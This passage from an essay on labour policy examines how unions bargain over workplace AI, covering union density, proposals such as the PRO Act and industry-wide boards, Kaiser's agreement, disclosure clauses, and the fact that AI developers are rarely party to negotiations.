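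Unions represented 11.2% of American workers in 2025, according to Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026). The share was about 36% in education, 4.4% in computer occupations and 1.1% in finance. Staff at a typical lender are therefore unlikely to have anyone negotiating for them over its AI models, and so are its loan applicants.

In November, the Economic Policy Institute published *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* with the technology institute of the AFL-CIO union federation and two other groups. The paper argues that workers need more power to balance their employers', and it urges policymakers to strengthen bargaining through bills like the PRO Act, which would fine employers that violate workers' organising rights and let arbitrators settle a union's first contract when talks stall. The bill should help more workers get a contract,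 but it would not by itself determine which technology decisions employers have to bargain over.

The Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy* recommends bargaining across whole industries and creating boards to set standards for them, which would include people whose own workplace has no union. Industry-wide rules would also make companies less afraid that rivals with looser limits will undercut them. But the people setting those rules would be further from the work. A board for all hospitals, for example, would know less about a particular ward than Kaiser's unit-based teams do.

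### The missing developer

All these unions negotiate mainly with the company that deploys the AI, and rarely with its developer. Phillips, in *WHAT WE'RE READING*, quotes a *Northwest Labor Press* story about a reporter in Tacoma who found a colleague's article republished without the colleague's style or name. Their employer, the newspaper company McClatchy, had run it through a rewriting tool powered by Anthropic's Claude. The reporters' union can bargain with McClatchy over when to use the tool and whose name to print. Anthropic doesn't employ the reporters, so it has no duty to bargain with them.

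An employer can only promise what it controls. It can agree not to discipline anyone on the basis of an AI score, but it can't guarantee that the developer's next update won't change the scores. It may not know how the developer tested the model for bias. Kaiser's subgroup discussed involving developers and vendors, but the agreement doesn't mention involving them. Kochan and colleagues recommend that the task force approach them anyway, since a customer of Kaiser's size could influence what they build.

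A union can get information about AI tools through the employer. The AFT toolkit quotes a contract for the Heartland Faculty Association that requires the college to disclose vendor contracts, data-collection rules and a tool's intended functions when a joint committee asks for them. An employer could go further and promise its workers that it will buy only from developers that share their test results and announce updates in advance. It would then be bargaining with developers partly on its workers' behalf.

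The AFL-CIO, the AFT and the Communications Workers of America work directly with AI developers, including Microsoft and OpenAI, in joint programmes that teach members about AI and collect ideas for better tools. After an AFT speaker described the union's work with AI companies to the Kaiser subgroup, Kochan and colleagues concluded that developers are "hungry" for such contact. These programmes may well improve products, but they are closer to consultation than to bargaining because the companies still decide what to build.

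Liability might give developers a stronger reason to listen. When IATSE's contract frees a film worker from responsibility for a tool's copyright breaches, more of the risk falls on the employer, which then has reason to demand guarantees from the tool's supplier. A large studio could probably get them, but a local newspaper or a school district would have a harder time because a developer can easily do without its business.
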